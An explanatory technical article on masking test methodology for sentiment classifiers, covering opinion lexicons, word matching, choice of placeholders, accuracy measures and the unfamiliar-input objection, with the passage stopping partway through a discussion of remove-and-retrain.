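# Masking opinion words to test what sentiment classifiers depend on

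## What the test asks and what a reader needs to know first

A sentiment classifier is a program that decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Companies run them over product reviews and survey answers, and researchers run them over political writing. A masking test is one way to learn what a classifier depends on. The tester hides the opinion words, which are words that usually express a judgement by themselves, such as "excellent" or "dull", and counts how many of the classifier's answers change.

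Take a short film review, invented for the purpose:

> I expected a dull film. It was superb, and I have already booked to see it again.

Its opinion words are "dull" and "superb". With a placeholder over each, the review becomes:

> I expected a [MASK] film. It was [MASK], and I have already booked to see it again.

A person can still tell that this review is positive, because people rarely book a second viewing of a film they hated. From the clause about booking, a person can even guess that the second hidden word was something like "superb". A classifier might also stay with "positive", if "see it again" tended to appear with praise in its training reviews. Or it might switch to "negative" because it weakly associates "expected" with negative reviews, or because the placeholder, which never appeared in those reviews, pushes the output that way. A classifier with two labels has to output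 one of them, so a right answer on one masked review could be luck, and testers need to compute a score over many reviews.

### Labels, accuracy and chance

Most sentiment classifiers learn from labeled texts. The labels come either from people who read and marked each text or from the reviewer's star rating. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes how developers fit the classifier on a training set, compare versions of it on a development set, and run the final version on a test set that they have kept back until then. Accuracy is the percentage of test texts that the classifier labels correctly.

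An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score from guessing. For *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early attempt to train sentiment classifiers on film reviews, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan collected 1,301 positive reviews and 752 negative ones. A program that always answered "positive" would have scored 63% on that collection. For their experiments they drew 700 reviews of each kind, which put the chance level at 50%. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example. If only 100 tweets in a million discuss a certain company's pies, a program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100 tweets.

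Accuracy in a masking test is best compared with chance, which is 50% when there are two equally common labels. A classifier that falls from 90% to 70% on such data has lost half of its advantage over guessing. If its accuracy falls well below 50%, the text left after masking is leading it to choose the wrong label more often than guessing would.

Research in this field often uses three groups of test data. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews and derives from a collection presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). IMDb contains whole reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The SemEval sets, which come from a series of shared research competitions, contain reviews with a separate label for each aspect of a product or restaurant, so one sentence can be labelled positive for the food and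 negative for the service.

Socher and colleagues provided labels for 215,154 phrases within 11,855 sentences, and the usual SST-2 training set has about 67,000 examples because it includes phrases as well as full sentences. Length is the bigger difference between the datasets. Masking two words can remove all the opinion from a single sentence, but it may hardly affect a full review because the reviewer has usually made the point several times.

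### How four kinds of classifier take in words

**Word counting.** The simplest classifiers treat a text as a bag of words, keeping the counts and throwing away the order. Naive Bayes, a classic method of this kind, gives each label $c$ a score

$$\text{score}(c) = P(c)\prod_i P(w_i \mid c),$$

where $P(c)$ is how common the label is in the training set and $P(w_i \mid c)$ is how often the word $w_i$ turns up in training texts with that label. The higher score wins. Jurafsky and Martin work through "I love this fun film" with made-up frequencies. In their figures "love" is 100 times as frequent in positive texts as in negative ones, and "fun" is 10 times as frequent. "This" and "film" are equally frequent in both, while "I" is only half as frequent in positive texts. If the two labels are equally common, the positive score is therefore 100 × 10 × ½ = 500 times the negative one. Now mask "love"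 and "fun". Only the ½ remains, and the answer flips to negative, entirely on the strength of the word "I". (Naive Bayes skips any word that was not in its training set, so here masking a word and deleting it come to the same thing.) The flip shows that the classifier needed "love" and "fun". It also shows that an answer on masked text can rest on a cue nobody would want to defend.

A recurrent neural network processes a text one word at a time, in order, and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, at each step. Gupta, Ranjan and Singh (2024) note in *Comprehensive Study on Sentiment Analysis* that plain versions are hard to train on long texts. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. Because the network processes words in order, a "not" can change how a later "good" affects the state. A placeholder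 also updates the state, and its effect can carry forward to every later step.

**Fine-tuned transformers.** BERT and its descendant RoBERTa are transformer networks. They represent each word as a set of numbers computed from all the words on both sides of it, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The units they process are actually tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin define as words or parts of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits rarer words into pieces, so a tester who masks only one piece of a long opinion word may leave the rest visible.

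The [MASK] token comes from BERT's pre-training, in which the model learns to fill in blanks in text from books and Wikipedia before it is trained on any sentiment labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding text. Of the chosen tokens, 80% were replaced with [MASK], a special vocabulary entry that marks a gap, 10% were replaced with a random token, and 10% were left unchanged. About 12% of all tokens therefore became [MASK]. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a programming textbook, illustrates the exercise by hiding the word "great" in "this movie is great". A masking test hides opinion words in reviews in the same way.

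Developers then fine-tune BERT by adding a small output layer that turns its summary of the text into a score for each label, and training the whole model on labelled reviews. Fine-tuning takes little compute and works well. Devlin and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2 with the smaller BERT and 94.9% with the larger, compared with 90.4% for a strong recurrent network of the time. RoBERTa is pretrained on the same fill-in-the-blank exercise as BERT, but without BERT's second exercise, which was to predict whether two passages followed each other in the original text.

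[MASK] appears in BERT's pretraining but not in fine-tuning or ordinary use. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and, to reduce it, did not replace every chosen token with [MASK]. A fine-tuned BERT has still never been trained on a labelled example with a masked word, so its output on a masked review is an extrapolation, and some of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. However, BERT was also trained extensively to predict masked words. In the review above, "booked to see it again" makes "superb" a more likely filler than "awful", so BERT may recover part of what the tester meant to hide and lose less accuracy as a result.

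Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models that work from left to right, predicting each token from the text before it. A user can get a sentiment label from such a model by asking for one, without supplying any labelled reviews. This is called prompting, and Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes it as the most common way to use pre-trained models. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and the textbook's examples include a request to label the sentiment of "The movie wasn't that great".

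Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model is not trained with a dedicated gap token, so it typically receives "[MASK]" as ordinary text. The tester must then make choices that do not arise with BERT, such as whether the prompt explains the placeholder and whether it allows "cannot tell" as an answer. Either choice could plausibly change the result, so a test report that omits the prompt is hard to interpret.

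### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a classifier scores 92% on normal reviews and 65% on masked ones. People tend to use such a drop to judge three separate things: whether this classifier needs the opinion words, whether the rest of the text carries the sentiment at all, and whether the classifier reads opinion words in context.

Test-time masking means masking words only in the texts given to a classifier that has already been trained on normal text. It most directly tests whether that classifier needs the opinion words. The result applies only to that classifier. Another classifier that also scores 92% on unmasked reviews might still score 80% on the same masked reviews, because it has learned to use more of the remaining text.

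Whether the rest of the text carries the sentiment is a fact about the texts, and it would be the same if no classifier existed. "The food was [MASK]" has no right answer for anyone. "How could anyone sit through this movie?", an example from Pang and colleagues, has no obviously negative word to mask and is plainly negative. Their experiments give some idea of how much signal lies outside the obvious vocabulary. Two graduate students each wrote a short list of telling words, and programs that simply counted those words scored 58% and 64%, largely because many reviews contained none of them. A third list, which the researchers drew up after a look at word frequencies in the data, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which few people would think of as expressing an opinion. ("Still" turns up in sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing".)

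Classifiers trained on the presence or absence of 16,165 words were more accurate still, at 80% to 83%. When Pang and colleagues restricted them to the 2,633 adjectives in the data, accuracy dropped to 75% to 78%, whereas the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind gave 80% to 81%. So a fair amount of the evidence in a film review lies outside its adjectives. But these are small experiments on 1,400 reviews, and adjectives are only a rough stand-in for opinion words, so the results do not settle how much evidence would remain after masking the words in a modern opinion lexicon, a fixed list that may run to thousands of positive and negative words. To find out, someone has to give masked reviews to people or train a new classifier on them.

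Reading opinion words in context is the hardest of the three to test by masking, because the mask removes the word whose treatment is in question. Jurafsky and Martin give the pair "I really like this movie" and "I didn't like this movie". One classifier might score "like" as positive wherever it occurs, while another might reverse the score after "didn't". Masking "like" removes the main evidence for both classifiers, so both may show the same drop in accuracy. To tell them apart, a tester has to leave "like" in place and change the words around it.

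Negation is the most familiar way that context changes an opinion word's meaning, but sarcasm and subject matter can change it too. Gupta and colleagues give the sarcastic example "Oh, great! Another delay!", where "great" is negative. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon (2020)* includes the sentence "The machine does crush ice!", where "crush" is praise for a blender, though the lexicon marks the word as negative. In "This is a love story", the word "love" describes the film's genre, not its quality.

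### Why relying on opinion words is not a fault

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test data but fails when a cue appears without the meaning it usually accompanies. For some tasks, a large drop in performance after masking is a fair reason to suspect that a classifier has learned one. In MNLI, a dataset where the classifier must say whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "never" tends to appear with the label "contradiction", although a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything. A classifier that relies on "never" is therefore using a shortcut. A large drop after masking "superb" in film reviews doesn't prove the same thing, because the reviewer uses the word to express the opinion that the label records, and a person who had to justify the label "positive" would point to it.

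Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make this argument in *UNMASK*, a study of unreliable cues in text classifiers, and report a small related experiment. Their automated system found ten word patterns in each of SST-2 and IMDb that strongly predict the label. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns occurred often enough to test on a BERT classifier. For the test, a language model rewrote texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning. BERT's probability for the associated label fell by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the thirteen patterns met the study's criteria for a shortcut. The result comes from one training run of one model. It also doesn't show how masking would affect the classifier, since a rewrite that preserves the meaning can express the same opinion in other words. It does suggest that this BERT didn't depend on particular words as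 long as the text still expressed the opinion.

The test is meant to detect classifiers that take opinion words at face value and ignore how context changes their meaning. Pang and colleagues found many reviews that would mislead such a classifier. In one, the reviewer writes that the film "should be brilliant", praises the plot and the cast, and then concludes that "it can't hold up". A classifier that only counts positive and negative words would probably label this review positive because it contains so much praise. Masking the praise would give that classifier a better chance of labeling the review correctly.

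## Choosing the word list and finding its words in the text

The simplest rule for a masking test is to hide every word that appears in a published opinion lexicon. This can spoil the test if the lexicon omits a word like "unwatchable", because the reviewer's verdict then remains in the text. Including a word like "hero" is also a problem, since masking it may hide a reference to a character in the plot rather than an opinion.

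### Hu and Liu's list and its rivals

The best-known list for reviews grew out of a system for summarizing what customers liked about cameras, phones and players, which Hu and Liu described in *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* (2004). They began with 30 common adjectives they knew to be positive, such as "great", "fantastic" and "cool", or negative, such as "bad" and "dull". A program then extended this set using WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and antonyms. If an adjective from the reviews had a synonym in the set, the program gave it the same sign as the synonym. If it had only an antonym there, the program gave it the opposite sign. Each new word joined the set and could determine the sign of others, so the program repeated the process until a pass added no words. It dropped any adjective that it could not connect to the set.

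When a word's synonyms and antonyms implied conflicting signs, the program kept the first one it found. The 2004 system also used only adjectives, so it ignored the verb "recommend" in "I highly recommend the camera", a limitation Hu and Liu point out.

The list in circulation today also includes verbs, nouns and adverbs. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* gives its size as 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words. Copies differ slightly. The version in the R package tidytext, called *sentiments*, has 6,786 words instead of 6,789 because it leaves out words with non-ASCII characters.

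The list is worth reading before use. The positive half, *positive-words.txt*, opens with a warning that a sentence containing a listed word does not necessarily express an opinion. It contains "excellent" and "enjoyable", but also "available", "enough", "hot", "fans" and "hero". "Detachable" and "cashback" make sense as positive words in gadget reviews and hardly anywhere else. A few entries, such as "envious" and "defeated", are odd choices for a positive list in any domain.

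The main alternatives differ in what their makers asked people about, as much as in size.

| List | Size | How its makers chose the words | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and Liu | 6,789 words | Seed adjectives extended through WordNet, with later additions | Positive or negative |
| MPQA | About 6,900 words | Earlier lists, extended with a dictionary and a thesaurus | Positive or negative, strong or weak |
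| NRC | About 14,000 words, many with neither sign | Crowd workers' judgments | Positive or negative, plus eight emotions |
| VADER | About 7,500 entries, including slang and emoticons | Candidates that ten people rated | −4 to +4 |
| Loughran–McDonald | About 350 positive and 2,300 negative words | Words from company filings | Positive or negative |
| labMT | 10,222 words | Common words that crowd workers rated | 1 to 9 |

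labMT, the list behind a tool called the Hedonometer, shows why a bigger list is not automatically better for masking. It gives "the" a score of 4.98 and "of" a score of 4.94, according to Mahajani, Srivastava and Smeaton (2023), in *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis*, so a tester who masked the whole list would blank out most of a text. A cut-off helps, but not completely. Raters scored each word by how it made them feel, which is why "food" gets 7.44 and "funeral" 2.10. Neither word is a judgment of anything, and in restaurant reviews "food" is just the topic. Gatti, Guerini and Turchi (2015), in *SentiWords*, describe a general trade-off: hand-made lists are precise but miss many words, while automatic ones cover more and make more mistakes. Their own automatic list gives scores to about 155,000 words, and it too would need a strict cut-off.

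For product reviews, the published comparisons favor Hu and Liu's list. Khoo and Johnkhan (2018), in *Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared six lists, including their own. Hu and Liu's was the most accurate on reviews when they only counted positive and negative words. With weights fitted to the different categories of word, four of the lists had similar accuracy, at 75% to 77%. Their own list was the most accurate on news headlines, at 69%. They recommend Hu and Liu's list for reviews, and I would give that advice some weight because they are recommending it over their own.

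### Matching, step by step

1. **Fix the list.** Save the exact copy, strip the comment lines at the top, and publish it with the result.

2. **Split each text into words and lower-case a working copy**, keeping each word's position in the original. Compare whole words only, because "fun" is also the start of "funeral" and "hot" the start of "hotel". Lower-casing catches "GREAT", but it also turns names into praise: "grace", "faith" and "dawn" are all on the positive list. A program that recognizes names, or a quick hand check of capitalized matches, removes most of these.

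3. **Look up hyphenated words whole before looking up their parts.** The list has "easy-to-use" and "first-rate" as single entries, and the copy of the negative half in stdlib, a JavaScript library, has "2-faced". If the whole word is missing, check the parts, which finds the "fun" in "fun-filled". The same rule finds the "free" in "sugar-free", so these matches need a look too.

4. **Look up the exact form, then the dictionary form.** Hu and Liu's list has seven forms of "enjoy", from "enjoy" to "enjoyment", but coverage is patchy. "Admire" and "admiring" are there and "admired" is not. A lemmatizer, which reduces a word to its dictionary form, turns "admired" into "admire" and finds the match. Apply it only to the text. The list has "helped" and "helping" without "help", and lemmatizing the list as well would add every "help" in the data. Stemming, which chops off endings by rule, is riskier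 still, since a common stemmer cuts both "generous" and "general" to "gener".

5. **Carry the match over to the classifier's tokens.** Do the lookup on words, then use the saved positions to find every token that belongs to a matched word, and hide all of them. Looking up the tokens themselves would miss long words that the tokenizer splits, and could match fragments that happen to spell a listed word.

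6. **Leave negators and intensifiers visible in the main test.** "Not" and "very" express no judgment by themselves, and hiding them would mix two questions, whether the classifier needs opinion words and whether it needs the words around them. A visible negator does leak something, though. Most people would guess that "the film isn't [MASK]" is a complaint. A second run that also hides negators shows how much this matters. Intensifiers that are on the list, such as "exceptionally", need a fixed rule as well.

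Here is the procedure on four sentences, with a count that adds 1 for a positive word, subtracts 1 for a negative word and flips the sign after a negator:

| Sentence | Listed words | After masking | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An easy-to-use camera that takes amazing pictures. | easy-to-use, amazing | An [MASK] camera that takes [MASK] pictures. | +2 |
| I admired Grace's honesty, but the film isn't enjoyable. | admired, honesty, enjoyable | I [MASK] Grace's [MASK], but the film isn't [MASK]. | +1 |
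| The machine does crush ice. | crush | The machine does [MASK] ice. | −1 |
| I kept checking my watch, and we left before the end. | none | unchanged | 0 |

Only the first sentence gets both the right mask and the right count. In the second, the mask covers the right words, but the count is positive even though the sentence is negative about the film. The −1 for "crush" is wrong in a blender review, where the word is praise, and in a product description, where it is neutral. The last sentence is clearly a complaint, but the mask covers none of its words.

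### False hits, misses and wrong signs

A false hit is a listed word that expresses no opinion in the domain being tested, such as "hero" in a plot summary. Masking it damages the text without removing any opinion, which can make a classifier look more dependent on opinion words than it is. A miss is an opinion that the list doesn't cover, so it stays visible and makes the classifier look less dependent than it is.

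Wrong signs do less harm, because a masking test hides a word whichever sign the list gives it. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes* includes a fridge review with the phrase "it keeps things cold and frozen", where both adjectives are negative on the list but positive in the review. A masking test should still hide "cold" here, because it is part of the praise. The sign matters only when the tester uses the list to predict labels. In that case, correcting the signs raised accuracy from 61% to 79% on 925 sentences from four domains, but the researchers had picked those sentences because they contained affected words, so the gain over all sentences would be smaller. Correcting the signs for each domain would still leave some errors, because a word's sign can vary within a domain. Gatti and colleagues contrast "cold beer" with "cold pizza", and a restaurant review could contain both.

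To estimate false hits and misses, draw a random sample of texts, say 200, and ask two people to mark every word that expresses a judgment, without showing them the list. Then compare their marks with the mask:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{masked words that express an opinion}}{\text{all masked words}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{opinion words that the mask covers}}{\text{all opinion words}}$$

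Suppose the mask covers 900 words in the sample and the readers marked 720 of them, along with 240 words that the mask missed. Precision is 720/900, or 80%, and recall is 720/960, or 75%. If the words were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points. Words from the same review are not independent, so resampling whole reviews gives a better margin.

A word list with 75% recall can still leave an opinion word visible in more than half of reviews. If a review has three opinion words and the list catches each independently with probability 0.75, the chance that it catches all three is 0.75³, or about 42%. So it is useful to report both the recall for words and the share of texts in which the mask hid everything the readers marked.

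The readers will sometimes disagree, and the report should include how often. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes*, two people who knew the products reached 0.82 when they judged whether a word had changed its sign. A random sample would give an overall error rate for the list, but these two people judged only words that a program had already flagged.

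Before anyone marks a full sample, a quicker check is to sort the listed words by how often they match in the data and read a few sentences for each of the top hundred, since common words account for most of the matches. Reagan (2017), in *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, tested six word lists on four collections of text, and ran further tests that removed words from labMT and reduced its graded scores to two values. Reagan concludes that word lists are unsuitable for single sentences but generally reliable on longer texts, and recommends graded lists for explaining what drives a text's score. These lists should cover enough of the text, with each word weighted by how often it occurs, so one missing common word such as "boring" can reduce coverage more than fifty missing rare words.

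The size of a word list is a poor guide to how many of its words will appear in the text being tested. Mahajani and colleagues found only 3,810 of labMT's 10,222 words in their texts from finance, news, social media and film reviews. Only 102 appeared in all four, partly because the news texts contained just 274 of the list's words.

### Alternatives to a fixed list

Human annotators can mark the opinion words directly in the test texts. They can leave out "love" in "love story" and "crush" in "crush ice", which don't express opinions there, and include opinion phrases that no list contains. This makes annotation the best option when the budget allows, but the cost grows with every text, and new data has to be marked separately.

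A tester can also train a simple word-counting model and mask the words to which it gives the most weight. The list then fits the domain, but it is no longer a list of opinion words. It would include "still" and the question mark, which Pang and colleagues found using word frequencies, and possibly an actor's name. Masking words chosen because they predict the label is also likely to cause a large drop in accuracy, whatever the words mean. The words should come from the training set, because choosing them from the test set partly determines the result in advance.

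The tester can also ask a language model to pick the opinion words in each text. The model can use context and costs less than human readers. But its choices may change with the prompt or the model version, so the tester has to save both the selected words and the instructions. It may also pick any word that hints at the label, which is also the problem with the simple model. The tester can measure its precision and recall on the hand-marked sample, as with a list.

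A fixed list is still a sensible default because anyone can rerun the test with the same words. If the list has poor recall on the sample, repeating the test with one of these alternatives shows whether the conclusion depends on the list.

### How well the list alone predicts the label

Before masking anything, it helps to measure how well the list predicts the labels by itself. This means adding up the values of the listed words in each text, calling the text positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below, and recording the ties. If this barely beats guessing, the list may have missed the opinions, and a small drop in accuracy after masking would be little evidence of what the classifier depends on.

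In *Lex2Sent*, Lange, Rieger and Jentsch (2022) made this measurement on IMDb film reviews, Amazon reviews of industrial and scientific products, and tweets about airlines. They doubled a word's value after an amplifier, multiplied it by −0.5 after a negator, and broke ties at random.

| | IMDb | Amazon | Airline tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and Liu | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| Khoo and Johnkhan | 70% | 65% | 63% |
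| Loughran–McDonald | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Always choosing the commoner label | 50% | 50% | 76% |

On the two sets of reviews, Hu and Liu's list is clearly better than guessing and the finance list is much weaker. The lists score similarly on the tweets, but about 76% of the tweets are negative (bottom row), so a program that always answered "negative" would beat all three. Hu and Liu's list classified 47% of the tweets as positive when only 24% were. The words may still be a good guide to the tweets' sentiment, with the cut-off at zero in the wrong place. When the researchers moved the cut-off to match the true share of negative tweets, the best of their six lists, VADER, reached 82%. This adjustment requires the true share, which a tester with labeled data knows.

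Hu and Liu's own figure from 2004 is higher, at 84%. It is an average over five products, ranging from 73% for a DVD player to 95% for one of the cameras. It isn't comparable with accuracy on whole reviews because it covers single sentences that express an opinion about a product feature.

Ties are worth reporting in a separate column, because the three short lists from Pang and colleagues differed much more in ties than in accuracy. The first student's ten strong words, including "dazzling", "phenomenal", "unwatchable" and "hideous", reached 58% accuracy and left 75% of the reviews tied. The second student's list had more everyday words, such as "bad", "boring" and "slow", and reached 64% with 39% tied. The researchers' own fourteen items reached 69% with only 16% tied, but the researchers had looked at the test data when they chose them.

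If half the ties were right by chance, the first student's list correctly classified about 82% of the reviews that weren't ties, compared with about 73% for each of the other two lists. These figures are probably overestimates, because the researchers broke ties in whatever way gave the best accuracy. But the first list covered so few reviews that masking its words would leave most of them unchanged, and even a classifier that depended heavily on opinion words would show only a small drop in accuracy.

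A list's accuracy also gives a rough idea of how much a trained classifier adds, if the comparison is fair. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026) compared two economic word-list scores with FinBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned on financial text. Human readers had rated 588 news articles, which the researchers sorted into negative, neutral and positive groups. FinBERT's scores put 66% to 68% of the articles in the right group, compared with 39% for the word lists.

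Much of that gap comes from the cut-off. The researchers called an article neutral if its score lay between −0.33 and 0.33, and the word-list scores rarely strayed that far from zero, so the lists classed nearly every article as neutral. The correlations with the human ratings differed much less, at about 0.75 for FinBERT and 0.70 for the lists. FinBERT's lead was wider on later articles that the researchers had held back. One of its scores explained 63% of the variation in those ratings, while the two word lists explained 30% and 18%. FinBERT therefore detects something that the word counts miss, but less than the accuracy figures suggest. A tester can avoid the same distortion by setting the list's cut-off on the development set before comparing the list with a classifier.

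## Replacing the words, setting controls and computing the result

After matching the word list against the texts, the tester deletes each opinion word or replaces it with something else. Every method removes the word but also changes the text in another way, for example by shortening it or adding a symbol that was rare in the classifier's training data. Both changes affect the classifier's output, and the controls and measures below are ways to separate their effects.

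### Six replacements

| Replacement | "The film was superb" becomes | What it removes | What it leaves | Classifiers that can take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The film was | The word and its position | The other words, often in broken grammar | All |
| Mask token | The film was [MASK] | The word | Position, length and a visible gap | BERT, RoBERTa and similar models |
| Unknown-word token | The film was [UNK] | The word | Position and length | Networks whose vocabulary has such a token |
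| Neutral word | The film was recent | The opinion | Position, length and grammar | All |
| Misspelling | The film was suberb | The exact spelling | Position, and the meaning for a human reader | All, with very different effects |
| Antonym | The film was awful | The original opinion | Position, length and grammar, with the opposite opinion | All |

Deleting a word shortens the text and shifts every later word forward. Length can carry information about the label, for instance if unhappy customers tend to write longer reviews. For that reason, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) replaces words with [MASK] instead of deleting them.

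The unknown-word token stands for anything outside a network's vocabulary. It is a fairly natural replacement for opinion words in an LSTM with a vocabulary of whole words, because the token usually takes the place of rare words during training. It seldom appears in BERT's training data, because BERT splits rare words into pieces.

Replacing an opinion word with a neutral one leaves a normal sentence, but truly neutral words are hard to find. "Okay" and "average" are lukewarm judgments. "Recent" is not a judgment, but it may have appeared more often in positive training reviews than in negative ones. Averaging the results over several neutral words makes the test less dependent on any one of them.

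Misspelling "superb" as "suberb" hides the word from a program that looks up whole words, but a person hardly notices the error. A transformer splits the misspelled word into pieces and may or may not recover the meaning. A drop in accuracy after misspelling therefore reflects how the classifier handles typing errors more than how it behaves without the word.

Replacing an opinion word with its antonym changes the true label. If "The film was superb" becomes "The film was awful", the classifier should switch to "negative", and an unchanged answer is an error. The tester has to score the answers against new labels and check those labels by hand, since swapping every listed word in a long review can produce nonsense. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports on a related edit, in which language models rewrote reviews to reverse the sentiment.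 With the two larger models, the predicted label switched in at least 94% of cases. A high figure is a good result in that kind of test, but in a masking test it would mean that the classifier could do little without the hidden words.

### How much the choice of placeholder matters

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words. The first three are deleting the word, replacing it with [MASK], and replacing its vector with zeros. The fourth changes a setting called the attention mask to block the word from the rest of the network. The fifth fills the gap with words from a language model and averages the classifier's outputs over them.

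The researchers trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2, and as many on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. [MASK] and the attention mask lowered accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did, and with BERT the zero vector lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than [MASK] did. Accuracy after filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

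Hase and colleagues reasonably take higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text is closer to the classifier's training data. But part of the advantage of [MASK] might come from BERT predicting some of the hidden words, which would leak information the masking test is meant to remove.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied what fine-tuning changes inside language models. To find which internal components a model uses for sentiment, they compared its runs on normal texts and on the same texts with the sentiment removed. They took short sentences that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly, gave each one to Llama 3 with its label, and asked for up to three words that most strongly indicated that sentiment. They then replaced those words with a mask marker. From the difference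 between the two runs, they estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the right answer, and ranked the connections.

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with "neutral", "blank" and "abc" as the marker to see whether the choice mattered. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.71 to 0.72, which they call strong. The rankings do stay broadly similar when the marker changes, but a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other. The check covered only the ranking of components in one small model, GPT-2 Small. Accuracy could be more or less stable than the ranking.

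A single placeholder isn't enough, so it's sensible to run the main test with the token the classifier is most likely to handle well ([MASK] for BERT) and repeat it with neutral words. If the two results differ by more than the margin of error, the report should give both.

### Prompted models

With prompted models, the prompt has to explain the placeholder. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, told their models that the paragraph could contain redacted words marked with [REDACTED]. They allowed the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". They used the same prompt for normal and redacted texts, since otherwise the change of prompt could cause part of the drop. On normal texts, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was about as accurate with this explanation as without it, and using [REMOVED] instead of [REDACTED]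 made little difference.

They avoided deletion because it can leave ungrammatical text, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses only [REDACTED] for the same reason.

Explaining the placeholder to a model doesn't guarantee a sensible response. The experiments in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* included reviews with all of the text obscured. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, labelled every one of them "negative". Only 19% of Llama 3's responses mentioned that the review was missing. Overall, hiding everything changed the label only about half the time, as would happen if a model defaulted to one label and had already given that label to half of the original reviews. It helps to run a few texts made up entirely of placeholders through any classifier before the main test, to see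 which label it favours.

### The unfamiliar-input objection

The main objection to masking tests is that a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar placeholders rather than from the loss of the hidden words.

The best-known demonstration uses photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) started with a network that recognized the objects in ImageNet pictures with 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant color, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

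Masking two words in a review is a much milder change than wiping out 90% of a picture. Even so, the effect shows up in text. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, studied iterative masking, which hides the words of a text one at a time, starting with the one that seems to matter most to the classifier, until the answer changes. They used the unknown-word token as the placeholder and tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. One example is a fragment of a positive film review:

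> The beautiful images and solemn words

The classifier gave this fragment a 99.1% probability of being positive. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" hidden, the probability was 71.7%. Hiding "The" as well raised it to 86.0%, and hiding "and" too, which left only "words" visible, raised it to 94.8%. The fragment's meaning would not explain that rise. Deleting the words instead of hiding them gave 88.0% for "The and words" and 94.6% for "words" alone.

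On SST-2, about 35% of the texts kept their original label at every stage of the masking. These texts averaged 12 tokens, and hiding two important ones moved a text's internal representation far outside the range of the training texts. Hiding a couple of tokens had a fairly small effect in longer texts, so a masking report should give the share of tokens hidden as well as the number.

A comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests that masking may be a poor way to choose between classifiers. The two were almost equally accurate on a set of unmasked Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Under masking, RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same throughout for 86% of the comments, and BERT's for only 9%. This gap isn't good evidence that BERT depends on particular words and RoBERTa doesn't, because about 91% of the comments were harmless. Hiding words in a harmless comment doesn't make it toxic,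 so there was usually no good reason for the prediction to change. The gap probably has more to do with how each model handles a string of placeholders. Crothers and colleagues advise against using such scores to compare different models, and suggest calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" so that readers don't overinterpret it.

Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is slightly off. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for a particular trained classifier, since the tester replaced some words and the output changed. The problem, in their view, is that people expect the result to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, when the response to a symbol that never appeared in that data depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

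Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking any word leaves the same input, a lone [MASK], which has no label in the training data. If the model happens to label it "positive", masking "superb" doesn't change the prediction, but masking "awful" does. With a different random initialization, the model could label [MASK] "negative", which would reverse these results.

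This version of the objection seems right, but it doesn't make the test worthless. In a long review with two words hidden, most of the input is still the kind of ordinary text the classifier was trained on. The objection is strongest for short sentences, where a placeholder may make up much of the input.

### Two replies that change the training

In Hooker and colleagues' solution, remove and retrain, the tester hides the chosen features in both the training and test data, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data containing the placeholders, a loss of accuracy is much better evidence that the hidden features carried information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to average out random variation between training runs, and compared the results with those from hiding the same share of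 features at random.

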